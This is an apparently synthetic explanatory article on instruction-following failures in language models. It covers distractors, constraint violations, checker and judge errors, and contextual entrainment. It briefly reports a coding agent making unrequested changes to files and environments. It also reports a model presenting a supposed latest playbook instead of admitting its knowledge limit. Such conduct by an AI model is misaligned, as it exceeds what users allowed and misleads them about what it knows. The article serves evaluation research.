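# Instruction following under distraction: why language models include irrelevant material and violate task constraints

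## Tasks, constraints and background material

A large language model is a program that produces text by continuing the text it has received. A user's request often comes with rules for the answer and background text, such as documents, earlier messages or search results. Answers commonly fail by breaking a rule, such as running to 300 words when the limit is 200, or by including material the user didn't ask for, often taken from the background text.

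A task is the work requested, and a constraint is an explicit rule that the answer must also satisfy. In the request "Summarise this report in under 200 words", the task is to summarise the report and the constraint is the word limit. Background material is text included with a request that is not an instruction. A distractor is background material that the correct answer does not need.

### Origins

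Research on these failures grew out of two lines of work that began separately in 2023. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) inserted one irrelevant sentence into each of 100 school arithmetic problems. A typical problem asks for Jessica's age, given that she is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years. The inserted sentence is about the age of Claire's father 20 years ago, which doesn't affect the answer of 24. By varying the topic, names and numbers in the inserted sentence, they built GSM-IC, a test of 58,052 problems. The OpenAI models of the day often failed problems in this test that they had solved without the inserted sentence.

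The other line of research tested whether models follow explicit rules. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a test designed to avoid both slow human grading and the use of a second model as judge. It has 541 prompts built from 25 types of instruction that a short program can verify, such as a fixed number of bullet points, a list of forbidden words or an exact closing phrase.

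Each line of research left out what the other studied. An arithmetic problem has one right answer and no rules of form, while IFEval consists mostly of short requests with no documents attached. IFEval has also become less useful as a measure. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) noted in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that models with as few as two billion parameters scored above 80% on it, yet GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on 58 constraints of types that IFEval doesn't include. A high score on familiar constraints is therefore weak evidence that a model will follow unfamiliar ones.

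### A running example

Suppose a user pastes in twelve pages of meeting notes with numbered paragraphs. The user wants three bullet points on the budget only, each citing the paragraph it comes from, with no names of staff. A model returns this:

> - The committee approved a 4% rise in the travel budget (para. 14).
> - Priya Nair reported that the website project has overspent by £12,000 (para. 31).
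> - The committee postponed £30,000 of laptop purchases until March (para. 25).
> - The office will move to the second floor in June (para. 40).

There are four bullets, but the user wanted three. The second names a member of staff. The third reports the decision about laptops correctly but cites paragraph 25, which is about parking, instead of paragraph 52. The fourth is true and correctly cited but has nothing to do with the budget. A check for factual errors would catch at most the wrong paragraph number.

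Paragraph 33 of the notes also contains a remark that somebody left for a colleague, "(turn this into a table for the board)". A model could mistake this background material for a request and produce a table, but this answer did not make that error.

### One stream of tokens

A language model receives the request and the notes as one sequence, although they look separate on the screen. A formatting script, the chat template, first joins all the messages into one text, with markers showing whether each came from the developer, the user or the model. Software then cuts that text into tokens, which are often words or pieces of words. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the result "a single flat token sequence". Where the material goes in that sequence is a matter of convention. The *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes two options that the model's developers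 considered: putting the instructions in a higher-level role and the material in the user's message, or putting the instructions in the user's message and supplying the material as context. They chose the second.

The markers are only tokens. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with ordinary computing, where a machine can keep executable and non-executable memory apart. Standard language models have no such partition. A model represents each token by a list of numbers, its embedding, and the word "table" starts with the same embedding in the user's request as in paragraph 33. The model has to infer from the surrounding text whether to act on the word or merely read it.

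The model uses this sequence to compute a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one by dividing each token's exp(logit) by the sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary. The system picks a token, usually a likely one, appends it and repeats the calculation. Any text in the input can shift the scores. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B's top continuations of "In Argentina, people speak the language of" were "love" and "football". Adding a sentence about Russian being the main language of Russia before this opening changed them to "Spanish", "Spain" and the first piece of "Castilian". The added sentence contains no facts about Argentina, but it happened to help in this case.

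Earlier text has this influence largely through attention heads, components that copy information from earlier positions to the current one. *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) describes the calculation. A head scores the match between a vector q from the current position and a vector k from each earlier position as z = (q · k)/√d, where d is the number of entries in each vector. It converts the scores into weights, exp(z) divided by the sum of exp(z) over all positions, and outputs the weighted sum of the information at those positions.

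Attention weights add up to one, so giving more weight to some tokens leaves less for others. A useful token with a score of 5 gets about 60% of the weight among 100 background tokens with a score of 0, but only about 13% among 1,000. This example illustrates how background can reduce the weight on useful tokens. It doesn't predict a model's answer, because real models have many attention heads, some of which score background far lower.

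### How models learn to obey requests

A language model that has only been pretrained on large amounts of text continues whatever text it is given. Lambert explains that, given "What is the capital of France?", such a model may go on to ask for the capitals of Germany and Italy. Instruction tuning trains the model, token by token, on pairs of requests and good responses until it reliably answers requests. Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning, which scores whole responses and makes high-scoring ones more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from a second model that has learned which of two answers people prefer. In a newer version, a program computes the score. When Pyatkin and colleagues trained models to follow constraints, they ran a small checking function for each constraint in the prompt and added up the weighted results, so a response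 that met four out of five constraints could score higher than one that met two.

Training language models to follow instructions had a large effect on obedience from the start. Kutomanov (2026) recalls in *Instruction Capacity* that people preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on demonstrations and human ratings, to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. These training methods still leave instructions and background material in a single stream of text, and the model learns from examples which parts to obey.

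### Three kinds of rule

A format rule governs the form of the output, such as its length, layout, required words or closing phrase. A program can check some format rules, such as a request for three bullets, but someone has to judge whether the output follows others, such as a request for a formal tone. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) separates hard constraints, on length and keywords, from soft ones, on method, style and structure.

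A citation rule governs which sources the answer cites, where and in what form. A citation can have the right form and still be wrong, as in the third bullet of the example, where the paragraph number is in the right place but is incorrect. Automatic citation checks therefore test whether the cited passage entails the text that cites it, according to the survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025). *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023) describes an early system of this kind, which also looked for citations that were irrelevant to the statement.

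Scope rules limit what the answer may cover. Examples include "budget only", "no staff names", and the main illustration in *Beyond Factual Accuracy* (Kim and Kim, 2026), a request to explain the fall of Rome from an economic perspective only. For an agent (a model that acts through tools such as a file editor), a scope rule limits what it may change. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) lists the typical breaches in programming work, including creating files nobody requested and modifying files unrelated to the job.

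### Kinds of background

Users choose some of the background material but never see the rest, which may include stored memories, old conversation turns and tool output. How background material affects a model's response depends on what the material resembles.

Unrelated text, such as the parking discussion in the meeting notes, has no connection with the request. Gao and colleagues use filler about green grass and blue sky, repeated many times, and random passages from Wikipedia. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) add irrelevant chat histories.

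A hard distractor shares the topic of the request and so looks relevant. Gao and colleagues find hard distractors by searching for passages that match the question's keywords, then removing any that contain the answer. In the notes, a paragraph quoting last year's budget would qualify. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) instead defines hardness by the passage's effect on a model. It gives the model one irrelevant passage and measures the probability that the model answers when it should decline. The passage counts as hard if that probability is above 0.8 and weak if it is below 0.2. The two definitions can select different passages, which matters when comparing studies.

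Instruction-like remnants are pieces of background material that read like commands. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives "(revise this paragraph)" and "Output as JSON" as examples, along with side remarks in emails and meeting notes. These remnants are not intended to mislead a model, unlike prompt injection, where someone plants a command in a document for that purpose.

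### Breaking a rule and including too much

Over-inclusion means adding material that the request excluded or did not call for. When the user has stated a scope rule, as with the office move above, over-inclusion breaks it. But each problem can also occur without the other. An answer with two bullets, both about the budget, breaks the format rule but includes nothing extra. If the user had only asked what the committee decided about travel, a paragraph on the office move would be unwanted but would break no stated rule.

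Kim and Kim's measurements show that a model can cover most of what a user requested and still include much that the user did not request. On their simplest questions, GPT-5, working without documents, covered 92.5% of the requested lines of explanation. But of the explanations it gave that were on the benchmark's checklist, only 44.4% had been requested. The checklist contains only factually valid explanations, so a test of accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

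Completing a task is also different from following its constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues discuss a request for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word twice. Many models write a usable recipe but repeat words, while models trained by reinforcement on constraints tend to follow the rule but write a worse recipe. Do and colleagues found that the agent Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, failed 1% of code-writing tasks and made unnecessary changes to the computing environment in 9.8% of them. In at least 8.8% of the tasks, therefore, it completed the work but also made unnecessary changes.

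### Two pass rates

The constraint-level pass rate is the share of individual constraints satisfied. The task-level pass rate is the share of tasks on which every constraint holds at once. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, writes them as formulas. For m tasks with k constraints each, let s(i, j) be 1 if answer i satisfies constraint j, and 0 if it does not:

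- constraint-level rate = (1/mk) × the sum of all s(i, j)
- task-level rate = (1/m) × the sum, over tasks, of the product s(i, 1) × s(i, 2) × … × s(i, k)

One failed constraint makes the product zero. If ten answers to the meeting-notes request each meet three of the four constraints and fail the fourth because of one staff name, the constraint-level rate is 75% and the task-level rate is 0%.

The gap between the constraint-level and task-level rates depends on whether failures occur in the same answers. If each of four constraints is met 90% of the time, the task-level rate is 90% when all failures occur in the same answers, about 66% when they are independent, and 60% when no two occur in the same answer. The two rates can also rank models differently. In Vasileva's tests, Llama 3.1 405B satisfied more constraints than Gemini 3.1 Pro (46.4% versus 42.1%) but met every constraint on fewer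 prompts (12.4% versus 39.4%). The task-level rate is the relevant one for a user who needs every constraint met.

### Four meanings of "more complex"

Claims that models break more rules "as prompts get more complex" can refer to any of four changes, and each tends to cause others.

| What grows | In the meeting-notes request | What tends to change as well |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant text | Sixty pages of notes instead of twelve | More passages that look relevant |
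| Difficulty of the task | Reconcile the figures with last year's accounts first | More reasoning before the answer |
| Number of constraints | Also stay under 60 words and use no percentages | Fewer possible answers satisfy everything |
| Length of answer or conversation | Thirty bullets, or the same rules twenty messages later | More places where a rule can fail |

Kutomanov argues that most studies of the number of constraints confound it with difficulty, because all the rules apply to one text and each leaves less room to satisfy the others. He cites a test by Harada and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro kept lines of code within 79 characters in 97% and 99% of cases when that was the only rule, but in 2% and 20% when five other style rules also applied. Such data cannot show how much of the drop comes from a limit in the model and how much from the rules being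 harder to satisfy together.

Longer conversations also appear to reduce compliance. In SEQUOR, a 2026 test that Kutomanov also reviews, compliance with a single constraint fell by more than 11% over 50 turns. The judge model wrongly rejected 11.5% of correct answers, and nobody has checked whether it makes more errors as the conversation gets longer.

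## How violations and irrelevant content are detected

Most published figures on constraint violations come from checkers or model judges. A checker is a short program that tests whether an answer meets a constraint, while a model judge is a language model that reads the answer and makes the same assessment. Both make errors, sometimes as large as the effects under study, and neither detects irrelevant material unless someone has first worked out what the answer should contain.

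### Rules that a program can test

IFEval checks each of its 25 types of rule with a function that takes the answer and the rule's settings, such as "at least" and "400" for a length rule, and returns true or false. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) reprints the function for bullet points. It counts the lines that start with a single asterisk or a hyphen and compares the total with the number requested. The same answer always gets the same verdict, but that verdict can differ from a reader's because the function ignores bullets drawn as round dots and counts a divider line of three hyphens as a bullet.

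Exact tests of this kind reject some answers that a person would accept. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a rule to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake". If the model puts the sentence in bold, the added asterisks break the match. They therefore report two scores. Strict scoring runs the function on the answer as written. Loose scoring also runs it on altered copies and accepts the answer if any version passes. Each copy omits the asterisks used for emphasis, the first line (often something like "Sure, here it is:"), the last line (often "Hope it helps."), or some combination of these, which makes eight versions including the original.

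In 2023, loose scoring raised GPT-4's task-level pass rate from 76.9% to 79.3%, and that of Google's PaLM 2 S from 43.1% to 47.0%. But it also passes some faulty answers. For example, an answer that exceeds a word limit by one line passes once the program deletes that line. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one.

Some checkers give partial credit. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses functions that return a value between 0 and 1, so an answer with one overlong sentence can score higher than an answer with many. Its "prompt-level" accuracy is the share of rules each answer meets, averaged across answers. Zhou and colleagues use almost the same name for the share of answers that meet every rule, so the two figures are not comparable.

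A rule checker also doesn't measure whether the response completes the task. Four hundred words of nonsense satisfy a rule requiring at least 400 words, and IFEval has no separate test for task completion.

### Errors in checkers

A checker can reject a compliant answer (a false failure) or accept a faulty one (a false pass). Stray markup causes many false failures. For *COMPLEXIF*, a test built from conversations with several rules, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) dropped a rule about sub-bullets partly because its checker fails any answer that uses an asterisk outside a bullet marker, such as for bold type. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), a checker treated the line that opens a code block as a short title. After fixing this bug, the researchers compared 19 checkers with labels from people who had not seen the checkers' verdicts. Eighteen checkers matched the labels on every sampled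 answer. The other, which looks for at least two named sources, wrongly rejected three of fifteen answers.

An audit in *CAPITU* (2026), a test in Brazilian Portuguese, also found that the checkers erred by rejecting good answers. A human annotator overturned eight rejections and none of 53 passes. Correcting the errors would raise most models' scores by only one or two percentage points.

Sometimes the test is faulty. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, had to repair several IFEval prompts before using them. One required at least four "#" characters, but the checker could count only the letters a to z. Another required the letter "o" at least six times, but the checker was set to require fewer than six. A third required the model to repeat a sentence that contained commas and also to use no commas. Such faults matter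 more as scores rise. GPT-5 scored 95.9% on the repaired test, failing about 22 of 541 prompts, so even a few faulty prompts would noticeably distort the failure count.

Checking programs can also make errors when they extract an answer from the reasoning or pleasantries around it. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of automatic checks used in training, mostly on mathematics and code. They report that the choice of extraction method alone can shift scores on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, by up to 10 points. In one audit, four configurations of mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same answers, all equivalent to the correct one. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of one configuration's failures. These figures concern final answers rather than format rules, but a program that looks for a closing phrase or a citation can fail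 for the same reasons.

When a checker wrongly rejects good work, it is easy to blame the model. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in the checkers of a programming benchmark, of which 24 rejected good work. In all but one case the researchers had at first blamed the model. But *Veritas* (2026), an audit of the official checkers of six benchmarks, found that they were more often too lenient than too strict. Gupta and Joshi's survey could reconcile these results. In it, whether a checker is too strict or too lenient depends on what it tests and who wrote it. Exact matching tends to reject good answers in unexpected forms, while a program that tests only part of the work tends to accept bad answers.

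Running known answers through a checker exposes many of its faults. A good reference answer should pass, and a copy with a deliberate violation should fail. Xu and colleagues kept a task only if at least one of eight answers from a strong model passed every check, which removes impossible combinations of rules. However, the reference answers for three of these tasks stopped passing after an update to the checking code.

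### Rubrics for rules that no program can test

No short program can decide whether a response keeps a friendly tone or stays on topic. For such rules, researchers write a list of yes-or-no questions about the response, called a rubric, and have a model judge answer them. In an example from Xu and colleagues, the developer's instructions set up a social media adviser called Pixel, whose knowledge of trends ends in early 2023 and who must admit this if asked about anything later. After several turns, the user asked which hashtags were popular "right now in June 2024". Gemini 3.1 Pro broke the rule by offering what it called the latest playbook instead of admitting the limit.

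The rubric for this conversation has six items. A program checks whether the answer contains an emoji, and the judge decides the other five, including whether the tone is playful but professional and whether the answer admits that its knowledge is limited. Gemini's answer failed only the item on limited knowledge. Searching for a phrase such as "I don't know" would be a poor substitute for the judge, because a model can acknowledge its limits in many ways, or use the phrase about something else.

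Rubric items must be worded so that the judge can answer them from the text being scored. Xu and colleagues therefore removed 462 items that asked about earlier turns or the whole conversation. In their benchmark, programs check 2,044 items and judges check 7,959.

### How far judges can be trusted

Harada and colleagues measured judge error using rules that a program could also check. With five rules per request, GPT-4o as judge marked 81.5% of answers as meeting every rule, while the program marked 57.4%. With ten rules, the judge's figure was 65.7% and the program's was 21.3%. The program's results match those reported elsewhere in the paper for GPT-4o's answers, so the model was probably grading its own answers.

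With ten rules, the judge passed 65.7% of the answers. If the program was right, at least 44.4 of those percentage points were answers that broke a rule, which means the judge passed at least 56% of all rule-breaking answers. With five rules, it passed at least 57% of them. The judge may therefore have passed more faulty answers because there were more of them, not because it became more lenient. The choice of grader still greatly affects the conclusion, since the pass rate fell by 16 points between five and ten rules according to the judge and by 36 points according to the program.

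Newer judges still differ in the scores they give. Xu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS 120B grade the same set of answers from 14 models. On average, Opus passed 68.1% of tasks, GPT-OSS 64.3% and GPT-5.5 61.2%. The highest and lowest scores for each model differed by 5.0 to 8.7 points. But the three judges ranked the models in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.97, where 1 means an identical order.

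On single items the judges agree less than the raw figures suggest. Opus and GPT-5.5 gave the same verdict on 94.5% of the items that needed a judge. But about 90% of items pass under any judge, so two judges who handed out passes at random at that rate would already agree about 85% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the most that was possible:

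κ = (0.945 − 0.85) / (1 − 0.85) ≈ 0.63

The other two pairs of judges reached 0.57 and 0.53, which counts as moderate agreement. Individual errors largely average out over thousands of items, so the ranking of models still holds. Averaging doesn't help a user who wants to know whether a particular answer obeyed a particular rule.

Agreement between judges also doesn't show that they are right, because they can share mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine frontier judges together provide only about as much information as two independent ones. They also report that judges accepted answers consisting of a single symbol, such as a colon. Averaged over such tricks, the false-pass rate was 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 6.0% for OpenAI's o1.

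Most of these errors are lenient, but a judge can also be too strict. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) describes a judge of format rules that was prompted to give strict, conservative verdicts. In an audit drawn from 200 sampled outputs, every disagreement with the human reviewers arose because the judge was too cautious, not because the output broke a rule. A judge's prompt therefore affects the results, and changing it halfway through a study can create an apparent trend. Xu and colleagues recommend using programs to check every rule that a program can decide, and using judges mainly to compare models under identical conditions.

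### Precision and recall for over-inclusion

A rubric made only of questions like "Does the answer mention the travel budget?" cannot detect over-inclusion. A model could pass by copying out the whole document. Measuring over-inclusion takes a list of the points that the user requested and a count of all the points that the answer makes. These give two scores:

- precision = requested points in the answer ÷ all points in the answer
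- recall = requested points in the answer ÷ all points requested

Suppose a user requests four points and the answer makes five, three of which are among the four. Precision is 3/5, or 0.60, because two of the five points were unwanted. Recall is 3/4, or 0.75, because one requested point is missing. Researchers often combine the two into their harmonic mean, known as F1:

F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) ≈ 0.67

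The harmonic mean stays low if either score is low. An answer that listed twenty points, including all four requested, would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.20. The ordinary average of these scores is 0.60, but their harmonic mean is 0.33.

In these terms, Kim and Kim's figures for GPT-5 are a recall of 92.5% and a precision of 44.4%.

Precision depends on what counts as one point. In the example with five points, splitting each of the two unwanted points into two smaller ones would lower precision from 0.60 to 0.43, even though the answer is the same. Precision also depends on which points enter the denominator. Kim and Kim count only explanations on their checklist, so an irrelevant remark that isn't on the list doesn't lower precision. *Veritas* found a more extreme case in a biology task, where a program computed precision over the correct genes only. An answer could add any number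 of wrong genes without losing marks, so a score computed this way doesn't measure over-inclusion, although it is called precision.

### The same task with and without the distractor

None of these scores identifies the cause of a failure. In the meeting-notes example, the bullet about the office move clearly comes from the notes, but the irrelevant paragraphs may not be why the model wrote four bullets instead of three. It might have done so with the budget paragraphs alone. To test whether a distractor caused a failure, researchers give the model the same task and rules twice, once with the distractor and once without, as in Shi and colleagues' arithmetic test.

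Comparing different tasks can't show whether long documents cause violations, because requests with long documents are often harder in other ways too. Harada and colleagues make the same objection to using IFEval to study the effect of the number of rules, because its prompts with three rules involve different tasks from its prompts with one. Their own test keeps 216 task descriptions fixed and changes only the number of rules.

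Suppose a model passes 85 of 100 tasks without the distractor and 75 with it. The drop of ten might consist of 15 tasks that went from pass to fail and 5 that went from fail to pass. Some of these changes would have happened anyway, because a model's output is usually partly random. Running the unchanged prompt several times shows how many. A distractor also makes the input longer, so a third version with neutral filler of the same length is needed to separate the effect of the distractor's content from the effect of length.

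The scoring must also treat both versions alike. If a document full of bold type leads the model to use more bold type, a checker that misreads asterisks will report more violations even if the model follows the rule equally well. Several versions of one task also aren't independent tests. Kutomanov cites work by Miller showing that correct standard errors can be about three times as large as naive ones when test questions are related.

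### Sensitivity to wording

A single pair of prompts can also mislead because small changes in the request alter the result. Dong and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B for the same pieces of writing at lengths from 50 to 800 words, in steps of ten. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" made many answers fail.

Dong and colleagues then built IFEval++, which adds nine variants to each of IFEval's 541 prompts. Three variants reword the request, three add a compatible rule, and three change a setting or the task, such as "around 450 words" in place of "at least 400". They call the added rule a distractor, although it is an instruction and not background material. To filter out faulty variants, they gave GPT-5-mini each prompt along with the checkers' code. In a test, it caught 2,997 of 3,000 deliberate faults.

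A model earns credit for a task only if it passes the original and all nine variants. On this measure, GPT-5's score fell from 95.9% to 78.4%, a relative drop of 18.3%. The small model Qwen3-0.6B had the largest relative drop, 61.8%, falling from 58.0% to 22.2%. The ranking also changed, with Gemma-3-IT-27B placing 17th among the open models on IFEval but 7th on IFEval++. Adding a rule lowered scores somewhat more than rewording did. GPT-5 passed all four prompts in a group 90.4% of the time when the variants only reworded the request, and 86.5% when they added a rule.

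Requiring ten passes lowers the score of any imperfect model, so these drops don't mean that a new wording makes GPT-5 fail 18% of the time. If GPT-5 passed each prompt independently with a probability of 95.9%, it would pass all ten only 66% of the time. Its actual score of 78.4% is higher because its failures cluster in the same tasks. Dong and colleagues also ran the original prompt ten times on four models, which gives a rough measure of how inconsistent the models are when the wording stays the same.

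| Model | Original prompt, one answer | Same prompt ten times, all pass | Ten different prompts, all pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.0% | 53.0% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2% | 67.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 92.1% | 85.6% | 71.0% |

For Qwen3-8B, more than half of the fall also occurs when the prompt stays the same, compared with less than a third for Llama. The comparison is approximate and probably exaggerates the share due to chance, because the repeated runs sampled tokens at random while the runs with different prompts always used the most likely token. Even so, every model did worse on the ten prompt variants than on ten repeats, so the wording itself does seem to matter.

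When all ten prompts had to pass, the pass rate fell much more for some types of rule than for others. Averaged over six strong models, it fell from 99.1% to 96.0% for including a title and from 79.7% to 38.7% for writing entirely in capital letters.

### Tests that models have outgrown

Xu and colleagues say that frontier models now score near the maximum on IFEval. In Harada and colleagues' 2025 test, OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, followed single rules of the IFEval type in essentially every case. Scores are lower on tests graded with rubrics. Kutomanov reports that GPT-5 averaged 77.9% on AdvancedIF, a 2025 collection of conversations with expert-written rubrics, where an answer must satisfy every item. On COMPLEXIF, published in November 2026, the best results were 48.4% for tasks checked by programs (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 76.5% for tasks with rubrics (Claude Opus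 4.6).

A test on which the best models score near the maximum can't rank them, but it can still provide the baseline in an experiment that runs each prompt with and without distracting material. If a model passes nearly every prompt without the material, most of the failures that appear when it is added are new. Very hard tests are less useful for this because a distractor can't lower a score that is already zero. Of the program-checked COMPLEXIF tasks that Xu and colleagues analysed individually, 36% were solved by none of the 14 models.

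### Scoring the meeting-notes answer

IFEval's bullet-point function counts four bullets in the meeting-notes answer, all marked with hyphens. The user asked for three, so the answer fails under strict scoring. It passes under loose scoring, which also checks the answer with its last line removed, because that version has three bullets. This is a false pass, since the user still sees all four.

Another short program could check that each bullet ends with "para." and a number, and all four bullets would pass. A program that searches for names from a staff list would find Priya Nair, but it might miss a nickname or a misspelling.

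Checking whether an answer follows the rule "budget only" requires a judge. The rubric item "Is every bullet about the budget?" detects the bullet about the office move, while "Does the answer discuss the budget?" would miss it because the answer does discuss the budget. A lenient judge might still accept that bullet because moving offices costs money, so the item should specify whether indirect costs count. Asking about each bullet separately would also show which one the judge rejected.

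For the precision score, suppose the list of requested points contains the travel increase, the website overspend and the postponed laptops. The answer makes four points, three of them on the list, so precision is 0.75, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.86. These scores are high even though the answer breaks all four of the user's rules, because precision and recall don't measure whether it follows the rules on staff names, the number of bullets or citations. None of the three methods detects the wrong paragraph number in the third bullet. The program accepts "(para. 25)" as a citation, the judge accepts laptops as a budget matter, and the point counts towards precision because it is on the list.

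## How words in the input become more likely in the output

In the meeting-notes example, the words "parking", "second floor" and "Priya" appear in the background material. Their presence makes a language model more likely to write them, whether or not they help with the request. This effect, called contextual entrainment, may be one cause of over-inclusion. It also makes rules that forbid a word harder to follow, because such a rule usually has to mention the word.

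### Contextual entrainment

*Llama See, Llama Do*, from May 2025, introduced the term and measured the effect with short factual questions. One question asks what colour mangoes are on the inside, and the model has to supply the next word, "orange". The researchers put one of four types of text before the question:

- a related fact, such as bananas being white on the inside
- an irrelevant fact, such as Ottawa being the capital of Canada
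- a random word, such as "Promotion"
- a counterfactual (false) statement, such as bananas being green on the inside

They recorded the logit of the word that came from the added text ("white", "Ottawa", "Promotion" or "green") and subtracted the logit that the same word had when the model saw only the question:

Δ = logit(word, given added text and question) − logit(word, given question alone)

A positive Δ means that the added text raised the word's score. The average Δ was positive for every type of text in all five models, which were GPT-2 XL and four Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. For true statements and random words in Llama-3.1-8B, it was between 4.0 and 4.9. Adding 4 to a logit multiplies exp(logit) by about 55, which makes a large difference to a word that started near zero. These are the average probabilities for that model:

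| Added text | Word from the added text, before and after | Right answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Related fact | 0.48% → 3% | 39% → 47% |
| Irrelevant fact | 0.008% → 0.25% | 38% → 35% |
| Random word | 0.034% → 0.35% | 38% → 34% |

Before the text was added, the words in it typically had a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. Adding the text could make them 10 to 100 times more likely. The effect also occurred in the instruction-tuned version of the model, where random words became about 100 times more likely.

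Even after such a rise, the word usually remains unlikely. An irrelevant word with a probability of 0.25% will seldom replace the right answer to a one-word question. But a long answer has hundreds of tokens, and twelve pages of notes contain thousands of words that could wrongly appear in it. Small increases might add up, although this experiment didn't test that.

Related facts made the right answer more likely as well, probably because they clarified what kind of answer the question needed. Irrelevant facts and random words made it slightly less likely. False statements raised the probability of their own words more than true ones did, even though the statement about green bananas doesn't contradict anything in a question about mangoes. So the meaning of the added text affects how much more likely its words become, but the results for random words show that the increase doesn't require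 a meaningful connection.

### How entrainment differs from induction

Researchers already knew of another way in which models copy from their input, called induction. When a model has seen A followed by B and A appears again, the repeated A cues it to continue with B. For example, if the notes contain "the travel budget rose by 4%" and the answer reaches "the travel budget rose by", induction makes "4%" more likely.

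Entrainment can occur without a repeated cue. The word "Promotion" appears once at the start of the prompt, and nothing in the question about mangoes matches the text before it. But the sentence about bananas shares wording with the question, so induction may contribute to its effect.

A repeated cue makes copying much stronger. When *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) removed the cue from prompts but kept the word to be copied in the same place, the attention heads selected for copying kept only 7 to 26% of their contribution to that word. Some heads copy both with and without a repeated cue, so induction and entrainment are different behaviours that share some components.

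### Entrainment heads

A small share of attention heads accounts for much of the entrainment effect. *Llama See, Llama Do* gave each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B a switch that sets the head's output to zero when off. It then ran an automatic search for the switch settings that most widened the gap between the logits of the right answer and the distracting word, with a penalty for every head turned off.

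For questions about capital cities, the search selected 36 heads. In one test, the false sentence "The capital city of Germany is Moscow" came before a question about the capital of Nigeria. "Berlin" and "Moscow" ranked second and fourth among the model's candidates for the next token. With the 36 heads off, the two words fell to 53rd and 68th. Across all the test questions about capitals, the distracting word's average rank was 1,757 without the added text, 38 with it, and 1,290 with the text added and the heads off. Turning off the heads lowered the model's scores on small tests of spelling correction and translation by at most about three percentage points.

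Searches on other relations, such as companies and their headquarters, selected roughly 3 to 10% of the heads. Each relation produced a different set, and the researchers concluded that entrainment heads are specific to a type of question. But when they repeated the search five times for capital cities, any two runs shared only 32 to 55% of the heads that either had selected. Finding different sets for different relations is therefore weak evidence of separate mechanisms.

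*From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) tested whether turning off heads found on one relation also reduces distraction on others. Zheng and Shi used 19 relations and placed a true fact of the same form before each question, such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo" before "The capital of China is". For each relation, they selected 80 heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Turning these off raised the right answer's lead over the distracting word by 4.7 logits on the same relation, 3.2 on similar relations and 2.8 on dissimilar ones, which is still more than half the gain on the same relation.

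Zheng and Shi also searched all 19 relations together, which selected 80 heads. This set shared an average of 33 heads with each single-relation set, compared with about 6 expected by chance. Of the 80 heads, 75 had appeared in at least one single-relation search, but this is weaker evidence of agreement because about 63 would appear in at least one of 19 random sets of 80 heads. Searches on Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B gave similar results.

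Turning off the shared set of heads did little harm to ordinary fact completion. The right answer was among the model's top three candidates 84% of the time, compared with 83% for the unmodified model and an average of 78.5% when a single-relation set was off. But on small tests where the model had to use examples in the prompt, the right answer was among the top ten candidates 61% of the time, down from 67%, so some of these heads evidently also help the model use relevant context.

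### Whole sentences

Over-inclusion usually involves more than one stray word. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, June 2026) reports tests of whole sentences on 26 open models. In one example, "Paris is part of France." comes before the question "Which country is Tokyo in?", and Liu and Chu measure how likely the model is to answer with the sentence about Paris.

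The sentence's log-probability rose by an average of 2.0 per token across six models. This multiplies the probability of a typical token by about seven and the probability of a six-token sentence by more than 100,000. Such a sentence starts out extremely unlikely, so the multiplier alone doesn't show how often a model will write it.

Liu and Chu therefore also let the models answer freely. Average accuracy was 74.1% without added text, 55.9% after a true statement about another subject, and 46.5% after a false statement about the subject of the question, such as "Tokyo is part of France." The drop after false statements reflects more than distraction, because a model may reasonably treat the user's text as evidence.

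Instruction tuning made the models much less sensitive to true but irrelevant statements:

| Model | Accuracy lost before instruction tuning | Accuracy lost after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 49.4 points | 6.6 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Mistral-7B | 12.9 points | none |

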